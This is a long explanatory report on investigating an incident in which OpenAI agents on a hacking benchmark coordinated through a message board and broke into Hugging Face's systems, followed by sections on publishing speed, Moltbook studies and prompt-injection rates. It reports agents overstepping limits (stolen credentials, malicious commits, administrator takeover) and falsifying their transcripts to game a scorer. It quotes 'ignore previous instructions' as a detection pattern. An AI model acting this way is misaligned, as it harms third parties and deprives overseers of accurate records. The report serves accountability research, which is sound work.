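The agents were working separately on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, some of them probably impossible. On 8 July they found a way to leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack that reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

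Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those records could show what the agents did to the company's servers, but not what they had communicated to one another or why they had accessed the servers. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July. The next day Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

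### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let in three outside investigators on 29 July: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. They had planned a single two-day visit but made three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work in enough detail for another team to copy much of it.

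| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7–13 July | Main period under investigation |
| 29–31 July | First visit, with about 80 transcripts at the start and 285 by the end |
| 5–6 August | Second visit, to find out how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts |
| 12 August | OpenAI confirms that the set covers only about 30 per cent of the attack and offers a fuller one |
| 15–16 August | Third visit, with about 1,200 transcripts that partly overlap the earlier set |
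| 19–24 August | Drafts, redactions and final edits |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish separate reports |

Both sides agreed on seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether ExploitGym had contributed.

The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask its staff for each new set of data.

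OpenAI also gave them free use of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates that they used about $400,000 worth in six days, nearly twice the yearly cost, before overheads, of the five-person team proposed earlier. OpenAI raised their rate limit tenfold between the first visit and the third. It also switched off filters that had interfered with the analysis, presumably triggered by all the hacking in the transcripts. A team negotiating this kind of access should ask for both changes before it arrives.

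The biggest gap was that the team couldn't use the model that ran about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant the team couldn't rerun an agent with a solvable problem, or without the message board, to see whether it still attacked anyone. METR's findings about motives are therefore based on what the agents wrote, without the controlled comparisons that attribution normally needs.

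### From chosen transcripts to a nearly complete set

OpenAI's staff had found the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. A security team looking for attackers might start that way, but in a study of how agents behaved, this method has the same problem as collecting screenshots, because the most conspicuous cases are included first.

METR asked for broader data on 3 August but offered to publish without it if the report stated what was missing. OpenAI accepted, saying the full request would take substantial extra time, but the plan changed after a simple test.

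The investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If the transcripts were complete, they should have found nearly all the writers. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found six. That result is compatible with transcripts being available for anywhere from about 16 to 68 per cent of such messages, so OpenAI drew a larger sample of 2,000 messages. It kept about 300 that were clearly about the attack and traced 25 per cent of them. Allowing for writers that the search had missed, it estimated the true share at roughly 30 per cent.

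For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July, from either of the two models, that contained the message board's address. This much simpler rule gave 1,196 transcripts and did not require anyone to judge which agents were important. The investigators then repeated the test on the combined set with 100 new messages.

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
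| Found the likely agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

METR concluded that agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. It found 99 of the 100 writers in its sample, which gives a 95 per cent lower bound of 95.3 per cent, so "well over" is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. The transcripts record a smaller share of the activity, because some stop early or lost material when an agent's environment restarted. METR puts that share at a bit over 90 per cent, based on 93 out of 100, which is consistent with a range of about 86 to 97 per cent.

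The test starts from messages on one board, so it can't detect agents that never used the board or conversations held elsewhere. METR found some of those conversations and thinks they were a small minority. ExploitGym had launched tens of thousands of agents that week, and the behavior of the 1,200 on the board is weak evidence of what the rest were doing.

The fuller set changed the investigators' understanding of what had happened, as well as the numbers. Until the third visit, they thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a large project. It was actually the name of two agents, one of which had handed out hundreds of assignments. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination had been. A report on 2 August would have appeared only 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure, but it would have missed most of this.

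### When agents can alter the record

During the third visit, the investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, recorded an action or a result that differed from what had happened. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool an automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. The investigators found little sign that agents were trying to hide anything from people.

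Even so, the finding matters to anyone who investigates agents, because a transcript is usually the best evidence of what an agent did. The case definition given earlier for threatening posts relied on one to confirm a case. Hashes and custody logs don't protect against this alteration, because it happens before anybody saves the file.

How much this matters depends on the question. If 96 of 1,300 transcripts had a few false lines, a count of the agents that joined the attack would barely change, but a close study of one of those 96 agents could be badly wrong. For any action that a conclusion depends on, investigators need a second record that the agent couldn't reach, such as network logs or the victim's server logs.

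The 7 per cent figure is probably too low. METR's first search for deception missed the alterations, and the later search that found the 96 missed at least one case the investigators already knew about. Skilful alterations are also harder to find than clumsy ones. METR argues that if agents had managed to falsify their records on a large scale, it would have expected to see some moderately skilful attempts too. That is reasonable, but it depends on those attempts being visible.

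The message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, the day after agents gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw an attempt succeed. It had no transcripts from 19 July, so it could not check whether any succeeded that day.

OpenAI's account of the tampering is hard to reconcile with METR's. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs its graders or monitors see, but METR found false results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both could be right if the graders and monitors read a different log from the one METR received, but OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether they do. The two reports came out on the same day and METR had not seen OpenAI's beforehand, so it had no chance to ask before publishing.

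### Using a model to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. If the average was three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours for each transcript and nearly 100 working years for all 1,300. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often managed other agents.

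The investigators ran 12 searches across the whole set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to alert a human. For every stretch of transcript, the model listed relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, and wrote a summary with examples. The investigators checked what they could by hand.

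The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten hits, of which three to six were real. While preparing an early graph, an analysis agent left out a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also wrote well over a thousand pages, often hard to follow, and the investigators did not have time to read much of what several searches found. They added some anecdotes to the report after leaving the building, when they no longer had access to the transcripts.

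GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to favor the agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, the model's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the write-up might have made it sound too serious, since the other agents on the board had approved the submission. METR warns that its anecdotes may therefore portray the agents too favorably, or as better coordinated than they were.

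A more basic worry is that GPT-5.6 Sol had run about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident it would have caught them, and says its method was not robust to a deceptive analyst. Vaid found that agents often cheat after seeing a cheat accepted, which makes it harder to dismiss the idea that reading about collusion affected the model.

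If the model that read the agents' reasoning was biased or dishonest, some conclusions would be affected more than others. The count of agents on the board comes largely from a text search that anyone with the data could repeat. The claim that agents rarely tried to deceive people is the most vulnerable, because it depends on how the model interpreted their reasoning.

Another team could reduce the risk in a few days, if the company allowed it. It could run the same search with a model from a different developer, ideally an open-weight one on the company's own machines so that no data leaves the company. It could also plant 50 transcripts with known misbehaviour among the real ones and count how many the model finds. If the model found 40, the team would know that the search was missing roughly one in five cases of that kind. People could then read a random sample drawn from all the transcripts.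 These checks would not catch a model that recognised the planted transcripts, but they would catch ordinary carelessness, which seems to have caused most of the trouble here.

### What only OpenAI could examine

METR and Redwood's 91-page report is mainly about one week and one message board. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's 37-page report covers the period from May to the repairs, but leaves out the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. METR describes that prompt only in outline. It told agents to solve each problem through one specified flaw and said that other approaches would fail.

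OpenAI could investigate how it had trained the models, which METR had agreed not to do. It searched millions of past runs and found that complex cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. In rare cases, agents had also learned to communicate through improvised channels. This is the best available evidence on the cause, but it all comes from the company whose training is in question. OpenAI published graphs of the trends but not the runs themselves.

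Another of its findings would be easier for an outsider to check. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 problems (22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the problems discussed on the message board. However, METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the problems are impossible, which would be at least 269. If so, models had "solved" at least 71 impossible problems. They may have cheated, since OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer, not the method. Alternatively, the creators' estimate may be too high.

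The reports disagree somewhat about motive. OpenAI's technical report presents the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, which was also the usual explanation in July. METR concluded that agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers and feared that the scorer would reject them. It had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Information about the scorer was labeled as a motive for 97 of them, and solutions or other agents' transcripts for 89. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or transcripts for about 30. METR hadn't checked these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. The scorer probably did matter more, but it would be a mistake to take METR's summary to mean that agents had no interest in solutions.

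OpenAI was also the only source on its own missed warnings. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, after a security alert, on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the server where they left their messages, and two days later the tests resumed. OpenAI accepted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. It deserves credit for publishing that, because METR's terms excluded judging how OpenAI had responded.

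OpenAI's reassurances need more caution. It wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But it had used what it learned from this incident to make its monitors better at spotting the same behaviour, so they should do well on this incident and could still perform much worse on the next one.

### METR's proposal and what it got

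METR published its own proposal for such investigations in late July, shortly before its first visit. It had already documented 44 cases across the major companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, inquiries into the worst ones. In a full inquiry, investigators would examine what drove the behaviour, whether particular training produced it, and whether the planned fixes would work.

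| What METR proposed | What happened in August |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| See complete transcripts or test environments | Nearly complete transcripts by the third visit |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope, though OpenAI searched its own |
| Retrain without some of the data to see what changes | Out of scope |

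METR had said that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could supply basic facts sooner. The August investigation was the narrower kind. It established fairly well what the agents did and what they wrote about their reasons, but it barely examined where those tendencies came from.

### Who controlled the investigation

OpenAI chose the period METR could study, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything METR read was from 7 July or later. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems continued until 19 July, so the investigators never studied the part of the incident in which the agents got furthest into the company's systems. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report except the broad scope and terms of the work. METR could say when a removal mattered, and it reported that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing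 important to its conclusions.

METR quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in its private report, and OpenAI let it publish thirty. METR had to paraphrase others, and one paraphrase begins "I could inspect the history surrounding the fix for related dangerous bugs". On the same day, OpenAI published what is almost certainly the original: "Could inspect commit history around fix for adjacent dangerous bugs, help peer." The paraphrase was accurate, which is reassuring about the rest, but the limit evidently covered text that OpenAI was willing to publish itself. OpenAI may have had a good reason to restrict the total, since competitors could learn something from a large amount of raw reasoning.

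METR took no payment apart from the free model use. It called the exercise "an excellent precedent" and praised OpenAI's staff for their openness. It stood by its substantive conclusions, but admitted in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. This unusually candid admission is a strong argument against relying on invitations, because readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without that worry.

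Critics of voluntary access have wanted investigators to have powers like those of air-accident investigators. In the United States, Congress gave the National Transportation Safety Board the right to enter a crash site, take the flight recorders, inspect company records and subpoena witnesses. The airline and the manufacturer send experts to help, but the board sets the scope and writes the conclusions. It usually publishes basic facts within about 30 days and a full report a year or two later. It can't fine anyone, and its conclusions about the cause can't be used in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to resist.

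An AI investigator with those powers could have demanded the records from May and June, asked why the tests resumed on 7 July, and ordered supervised runs of the encrypted model. It would still have needed OpenAI's staff to explain the data and a model to read it. Its speed is harder to predict. METR began eight days after OpenAI's disclosure and published 28 days later, about as fast as the board's preliminary reports. A new agency would have to hire people who understand these systems, and most of them work for the companies or know people who do. Compulsory powers would probably help most when a company refuses to cooperate, and OpenAI mostly cooperated.

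### Agreements since September 2026

Access has since broadened but remains voluntary. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their work would include reporting incidents and checking whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

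On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR's team had started. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge doesn't by itself determine what evaluators may see or publish.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and use of its internal tools. It has no veto over their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require them to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The main advantage in a sudden incident would be speed, because a team that already has accounts, desks and some knowledge of the systems could ask staff to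 preserve logs on the first day. By contrast, METR reached OpenAI more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

Gyges (2026) had already rejected the comparison with bank supervisors in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's published standard for independence rules out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Gyges would apply something closer to the rules for accountants, which would treat having lived with or dated the people being audited as a conflict. That standard is better for public trust, but it might exclude many of the people able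 to do the work. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a bank can't remove its supervisor.

The first large test came on 5 November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research rather than investigating an incident, but it showed how the terms worked. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can check more of the reasoning in the report by the investigators at OpenAI, although those investigators had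 seen less of the company.

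## Checking and publishing results within days

METR published its report 28 days after its first visit to OpenAI. A team working from public data can publish far sooner because it doesn't need a company's permission, but it has to decide for itself how much checking is enough, which includes deciding where to publish.

| Outlet | Usual time | Checks before publication | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
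| Post on social media or the team's website | Minutes to hours | Only the team's own | The author can edit or delete it without trace |
| Short report with data, in a public repository | Hours to a day | Only the team's own | Each version keeps its date and stays available |
| Preprint | A day to a week or so | Moderators look at scope and form, not at whether the results are right | Earlier versions usually stay public, even after a withdrawal |
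| Rapidly reviewed paper | A week to two months or more | Outside experts read it | The journal keeps it, with any correction or retraction attached |

Researchers can publish one finding through several of these outlets. On 31 January 2026, Simula put its first Moltbook report on Zenodo, a free repository for research files. The Zenodo record shows the file's version, date and hash. The researchers described their full archive in a longer paper after mid-April.

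### Preprints and reviewed papers during COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic was the largest test so far of publishing before peer review. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* examined 139 studies that existed in more than one version. Results changed in 30 per cent of them, and the abstract's conclusion changed in 24 per cent. In 21 per cent the change in results was important, meaning that the estimated effect changed by at least a tenth or that the result crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

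Peer review didn't cause all of these changes. Many of the comparisons were between two versions of a preprint, and a third of the changes in results came with a change in sample size, so some authors had probably just added patients. The 139 studies were also only a quarter of the full sample, because the rest had a single version and couldn't be compared.

Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, compared preprints with the journal articles they became during the first four months of the pandemic. The conclusions in the abstract changed in 17.2 per cent of COVID-19 papers and 7.2 per cent of others, and most of those changes did not overturn the paper's message. This is reassuring about preprints that journals accepted quickly, but it is little evidence about those that no journal accepted, which were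 presumably worse.

One of the worst appeared on 31 January 2020, when researchers in Delhi posted a preprint on bioRxiv, a server for biology. They had found four short insertions in the new virus's spike protein that resembled parts of HIV, and thought the resemblance was unlikely to be chance. Other scientists objected within hours that such short stretches match many kinds of organisms. Proteins are built from 20 amino acids, so a given run of six should turn up by chance about once in every 64 million positions (20⁶). Public databases held tens of billions of amino acids, enough for hundreds of chance matches. The researchers withdrew the preprint on 2 February, but in April the Nobel laureate Luc Montagnier was repeating a version of its claim on French television.

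Peer review did not stop a more damaging error that spring. On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 hospital patients that linked the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death. The data came from a company called Surgisphere. Within days, the World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug. Outside researchers noticed oddities in the study, including more deaths in Australian hospitals than Australia had officially recorded. Surgisphere would not give independent auditors the full data, and three of the four authors retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after publication. *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another Surgisphere paper the same day.

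In both cases, outside readers found the fault after publication. The reviewers at *The Lancet* had judged a manuscript without seeing the hospital records behind it. So for a team in a hurry, releasing the data probably improves reliability more than having reviewers approve the text alone.

Serge Horbach, who studies scholarly publishing, found that for coronavirus papers, 14 medical journals cut the time between submission and publication from 117 days to 60. At that speed, a Moltbook paper submitted on 2 February 2026 would still have come out in April, after the sale to Meta.

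*Royal Society Open Science* tried rapid registered reports, in which reviewers judge the question and method before there are results, and the journal commits to publishing whatever the researchers find. It aimed to return the first reviews of a COVID-19 study plan within seven days, using volunteers who had agreed to respond in a day or two. MIT Press set up *Rapid Reviews: COVID-19*, which commissioned public reviews of preprints that were already circulating. In September 2020 it published severe reviews of a preprint claiming that the virus came from a laboratory. The reviews appeared within about three weeks of the preprint, but long after television had covered the claim.

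Seven days is too long to wait during an AI event, so a team could submit its sleeping protocol as a registered report beforehand, with the tests and the rules for interpreting them already fixed. A journal might find the plan too vague, since nobody knows what the event will be. A narrow plan, such as a standard comparison of a model before and after an update, would have a better chance of being accepted.

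### How many Moltbook papers, and what they concluded

There are two counts of the first Moltbook papers. In *OpenClaw, Moltbook, and ClawdLab*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) searched four databases between 30 January and 10 February and found six. Greyling listed seventeen and wrote that they had appeared in two weeks. The lists share only three titles, so together they name twenty works.

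At least nine works came out in the two weeks after launch, which ended on 11 February, or eight without a security study that tested add-ons for OpenClaw instead of Moltbook. At least twenty were out by the end of February. Six is too low for the first two weeks because the search missed Li's first version, from 7 February, and De Marzo and Garcia's preprint on collective behaviour, posted on 9 February. Holtz's results, which had been in the press since 2 February, also count. Seventeen is too high because Greyling's list includes the paper by Weidener and colleagues, who were still searching on 10 February, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, which probably dates from about 13 February, judging by its arXiv number. (arXiv, the largest preprint server, numbers papers as they arrive.)

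The studies differed on whether the agents had formed a society. Simon (2026) wrote in *The Crowd in the Machine* that studies of the site "reach opposite conclusions about whether anything is really happening there". The table includes one later study, from April, by Zerhoudi and colleagues.

| Study | What the researchers examined | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Descriptions of 12,758 communities | Agents organise themselves into communities with a reproducible structure |
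| Manik and Wang | Replies to risky instructions | Agents enforce norms on one another |
| Holtz | Replies and threads | Either a thin imitation of social life or something unlike human conversation |
| *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* | Whether agents' writing changes after contact | Agents interact without influencing each other |
| *Agents in the Wild* | Both content and replies | A society in what agents write, an illusion in how they interact |
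| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Replies, votes, topics and the site's instructions | The form of social media without its function |

Researchers tended to find a society when they read what agents wrote, but mostly not when they measured whether agents responded to one another. *Agents in the Wild* found evidence for both conclusions in the same data. There were 50 communities devoted to religion, including worship of a lobster god, but 47.3 per cent of all communities died within an hour of being created. Only 4.1 per cent of the pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions.

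That last figure deserved more suspicion than it got, because the collectors had missed so many comments. Suppose 30 per cent of pairs exchange one comment each way, and a crawler catches 18 per cent of comments at random. It will usually record only one side of an exchange, and the measured share of two-way pairs will fall to about 4 per cent. Researchers could not rule this out from the early data alone. The finding held up when Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 6.7 million comments and still found only 3.3 per cent, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms.

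Other results conflict more directly. Greyling summarised the papers as finding that triangles, groups of three agents all linked to each other, are largely missing from Moltbook. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports high clustering, which normally means many triangles. How many triangles there are depends partly on what counts as a link. *Let There Be Claws* used two definitions, one based on direct comments and one on taking part in the same discussion. If everyone who comments on a post is linked, any three commenters form a triangle, even if none of them has read the others' comments.

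According to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*, the socialisation study tested collective memory directly by planting 45 posts that asked agents about influential users and notable posts. Only 15 received any comment, and five of those drew a reference to a user or post, mostly an invalid one. More than half of all posts on Moltbook got no comments anyway, so the 30 posts without comments are weak evidence about collective memory, and only the other 15 tested it.

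Later work suggests that part of the disagreement was about a file of instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored suggestions, such as upvoting good posts, until Moltbook made them explicit steps in the checklist the agents ran. Simon thinks agents coordinate when they share a task that matters, as OpenAI's did on their message board, and that Moltbook gave its agents no such task. This is plausible, but the two groups of agents also differed in models, training and instructions. Simon cites a benchmark on which agents had every reason to cooperate and still failed.

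It is also unclear whether Moltbook's agents form a "society". Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, require four things of a society: members with their own objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and lasting large-scale interaction. They accept that Moltbook has the scale, but think public records can't show how much its agents decided for themselves. Ting et al. (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, doubt that comparison with human networks is much use, because agents have different motives. The reply counts from February have held up well, but more counting could not settle whether they describe a society.

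### Prompt injection: from 2.6 to 0.35 per cent

Prompt injection is text written to hijack an AI system that reads it. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) reported it in 506 posts from the first 72 hours, or 2.6 per cent of all content. In the 78-day archive, Gautam and colleagues flagged 9,247 posts, or 0.35 per cent, about a seventh of the earlier rate. Their archive paper does not compare the two figures.

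| | First report | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 28–31 January | 27 January–14 April |
| Posts flagged | 506 | 9,247 |
| All posts | 19,802 | 2,615,098 |
| Share flagged | 2.6% | 0.35% |
| Share if cryptocurrency posts are left out | up to 3.2% | up to 0.98% |

Both rates use posts as the denominator, so the denominator doesn't explain the difference between them. The first report's phrase "all content" suggests posts and comments together, but 506 is 2.6 per cent of the posts alone. Including the 2,812 comments in that report's total would only lower its rate to 2.2 per cent.

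The period matters more, because the mix of posts changed. Cryptocurrency posts made up 19.3 per cent of the first sample and 64.1 per cent of the archive, and a flood of token entries dilutes everything else. The last row of the table removes them from both totals, on the generous assumption that none contained an injection. The gap shrinks from sevenfold to about threefold. (The two crypto counts may not use the same rule either, so this is rough.)

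The remaining gap could reflect a real decline or a change of definition. Gautam and colleagues searched for 11 text patterns, including "AI agents reading this" and "ignore previous instructions", and published the list. The first report has no such list, but 60 of its posts, 59 of them duplicates, came from one account, "thehackerman", and contained phrases that the 11 patterns would catch. The newer rule would flag at least these 60 of the 19,802 early posts, or 0.3 per cent. The change of definition would explain nearly the whole gap if the rule flagged few others, and none of it if the rule flagged all 506.

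The published figures aren't enough to narrow that range, but someone could narrow it in an afternoon by running the 11 patterns on the posts from the first three days. The data and code are public, and the full analysis takes about 90 minutes on a laptop. Even then, neither rate would be a reliable measure of attacks, because nobody has measured how often the patterns are wrong. They would match a harmless tutorial containing a command to Moltbook's API but miss a persuasive appeal in plain English.

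Two other figures could easily be mistaken for rival estimates. *Agents in the Wild* gives 3.7 per cent for prompt injection, but this appears to be a share of attacks, not of posts. Keane, in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, counted posts and comments together, and about two-thirds of the first collection were comments.

Meanwhile, about four weeks after the launch, Tran cited the first number, 506 "attacks", as early evidence that the danger wasn't hypothetical. The posts were real, but the data contained no evidence that any agent had obeyed them. Even so, the abstract on Simula's Zenodo record calls manipulation between AIs "both effective and scalable".

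### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI and improves its moderation. Volunteers moderate the submissions, which rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

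The limit covers all subjects together and counts rejected papers, according to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026). It doesn't count papers that a co-author submits. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having their members take turns submitting. The limit has not reduced total submissions so far. They reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

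Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have. The objection is fair, given that Avasthi's experiments run overnight. But readers' time is also limited. Twenty papers appeared on one website in a month, several of them using the same data, and that was already more than most people could compare.

The limit is a minor problem for a rapid team. Five people could submit ten papers a month. Someone working alone, as Holtz and Li did, can submit two, and a paper that moderators reject still counts. New versions of an existing paper don't count toward the limit, and arXiv restricts them to one a week only after the fifth. It therefore makes sense to post one preprint per event and keep revising it. Avasthi notes that arXiv has also begun to require peer review of position papers and review articles before it accepts them, so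 quick commentaries may have to go elsewhere. Zenodo is the obvious place for a report in the first few days.

### A publishing procedure

Each of the following steps would have prevented a specific fault in the early Moltbook work, though no one has tested them as a set. They should take about a day.

1. Sort every sentence into what the team saw and what it infers. Simon did this for the OpenAI incidents, keeping apart the agents' own words, the investigators' paraphrases and Simon's own interpretation.
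2. Give each claim a confidence level with a stated meaning. High could mean a 95 per cent chance of being right, moderate 75 and low 50. After 20 high-confidence claims the team can look back, and if five have failed, its "high" is really "moderate".
3. Ask one colleague who did not write the draft to spend half a day trying to refute it. The Washington election team had several people read each draft, but a reader with orders to break the main claim will probably find more than one who is checking for errors in general.
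4. Release the data and the code, including search patterns and instructions to any model that labelled the posts. If some data must stay private, release the counts and explain what is missing.
5. Put a date and version number on the first page, with the period the data cover and a list of what changed since the last version.
6. Announce a correction everywhere the team announced the claim, and write to the journalists and authors who repeated it.

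Applied to the first Moltbook report, the first two steps might have produced this:

| Claim | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 506 of 19,802 collected posts contain instructions aimed at agents | Seen, under a rule the authors should publish | High |
| About 2.6 per cent of all posts in the first three days did | Inferred from a sample of nearly half the site's posts | Moderate |
| Agents obeyed the instructions | Inferred, with no transcripts | Low |
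| The mood of the site was deteriorating fast | Inferred from an automatic score | Low |

The last claim is a good example of what a hostile colleague can catch. Riegler and Gautam presented a 43 per cent fall in sentiment over 72 hours as a critical finding. They measured it from 28 January, when Holtz counted only 44 posts on the whole site. Measured from the next day, the fall is 24 per cent. The archive paper gives the share of two-way links between agents as 5.85 per cent, but its own counts, 1,774 reciprocal pairs among 127,238 links, imply about 2.8 per cent under the usual definition. There may be a good explanation, but a colleague who checked the arithmetic would have asked for it.

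The report also describes the agents as posting "without direct human oversight", while Simula elsewhere calls them "agents instructed by humans". Someone who finds only the report will be misled. A dated note on the Zenodo page would fix that.

### The case for waiting

Some researchers would rather publish nothing until they are sure, and considerable evidence supports them. One in five of the COVID-19 studies with several versions changed in an important way. The result of Li's comparison of comments reversed within five days. Others also build on early results before anyone has checked them. *Governance by Design* (2026), a proposal for governing agents across the internet, bases several key empirical claims on unreviewed Moltbook preprints, as it acknowledges. The same can happen in medicine, where four leading journals let authors cite preprints, according to *Reliability of citations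 of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19*.

But if researchers keep quiet, other people will still explain the event. Simon had earlier studied the kidnapping of three Israeli teenagers, when a military gag order kept official information from the public. Rumours spread on WhatsApp, and officials corrected none of them during the operation. Simon contrasts this with a study of an earthquake in which Twitter users questioned false rumours more often than true reports, and suggests the difference is whether people have something to check a claim against. Hardly anyone had that during Moltbook's first weekend, but with a searchable copy of the site, people could have identified some of the fake screenshots on the day they appeared, without any theory about agents.

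This favours publishing observations early and holding back explanations. On the first day, a team can publish counts, report which originals are missing and issue security warnings, as long as the warnings don't help attackers. It should wait if it is about to accuse a named person, if a two-day test could overturn its explanation, or if readers may act on the result in ways that are hard to undo. The World Health Organization acted on a result in this way when it paused its trial. If a journalist asks in the meantime whether the agents have formed a society, the team can say it doesn't know and send the reply counts.

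## Legal access, privacy and pressure on researchers

A team can release its data on the first day only if it had the right to collect and share them, and the law on this is still unsettled. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, a research centre in Berlin, independent researchers used to have to either work in a legal grey zone and risk retaliation or depend on the companies they were studying.

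### Scraping public pages

Scraping means using a program to copy web pages or data in bulk. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In 2022 a federal appeals court held, in a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, that scraping pages anyone can see without logging in probably doesn't break that law. But a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

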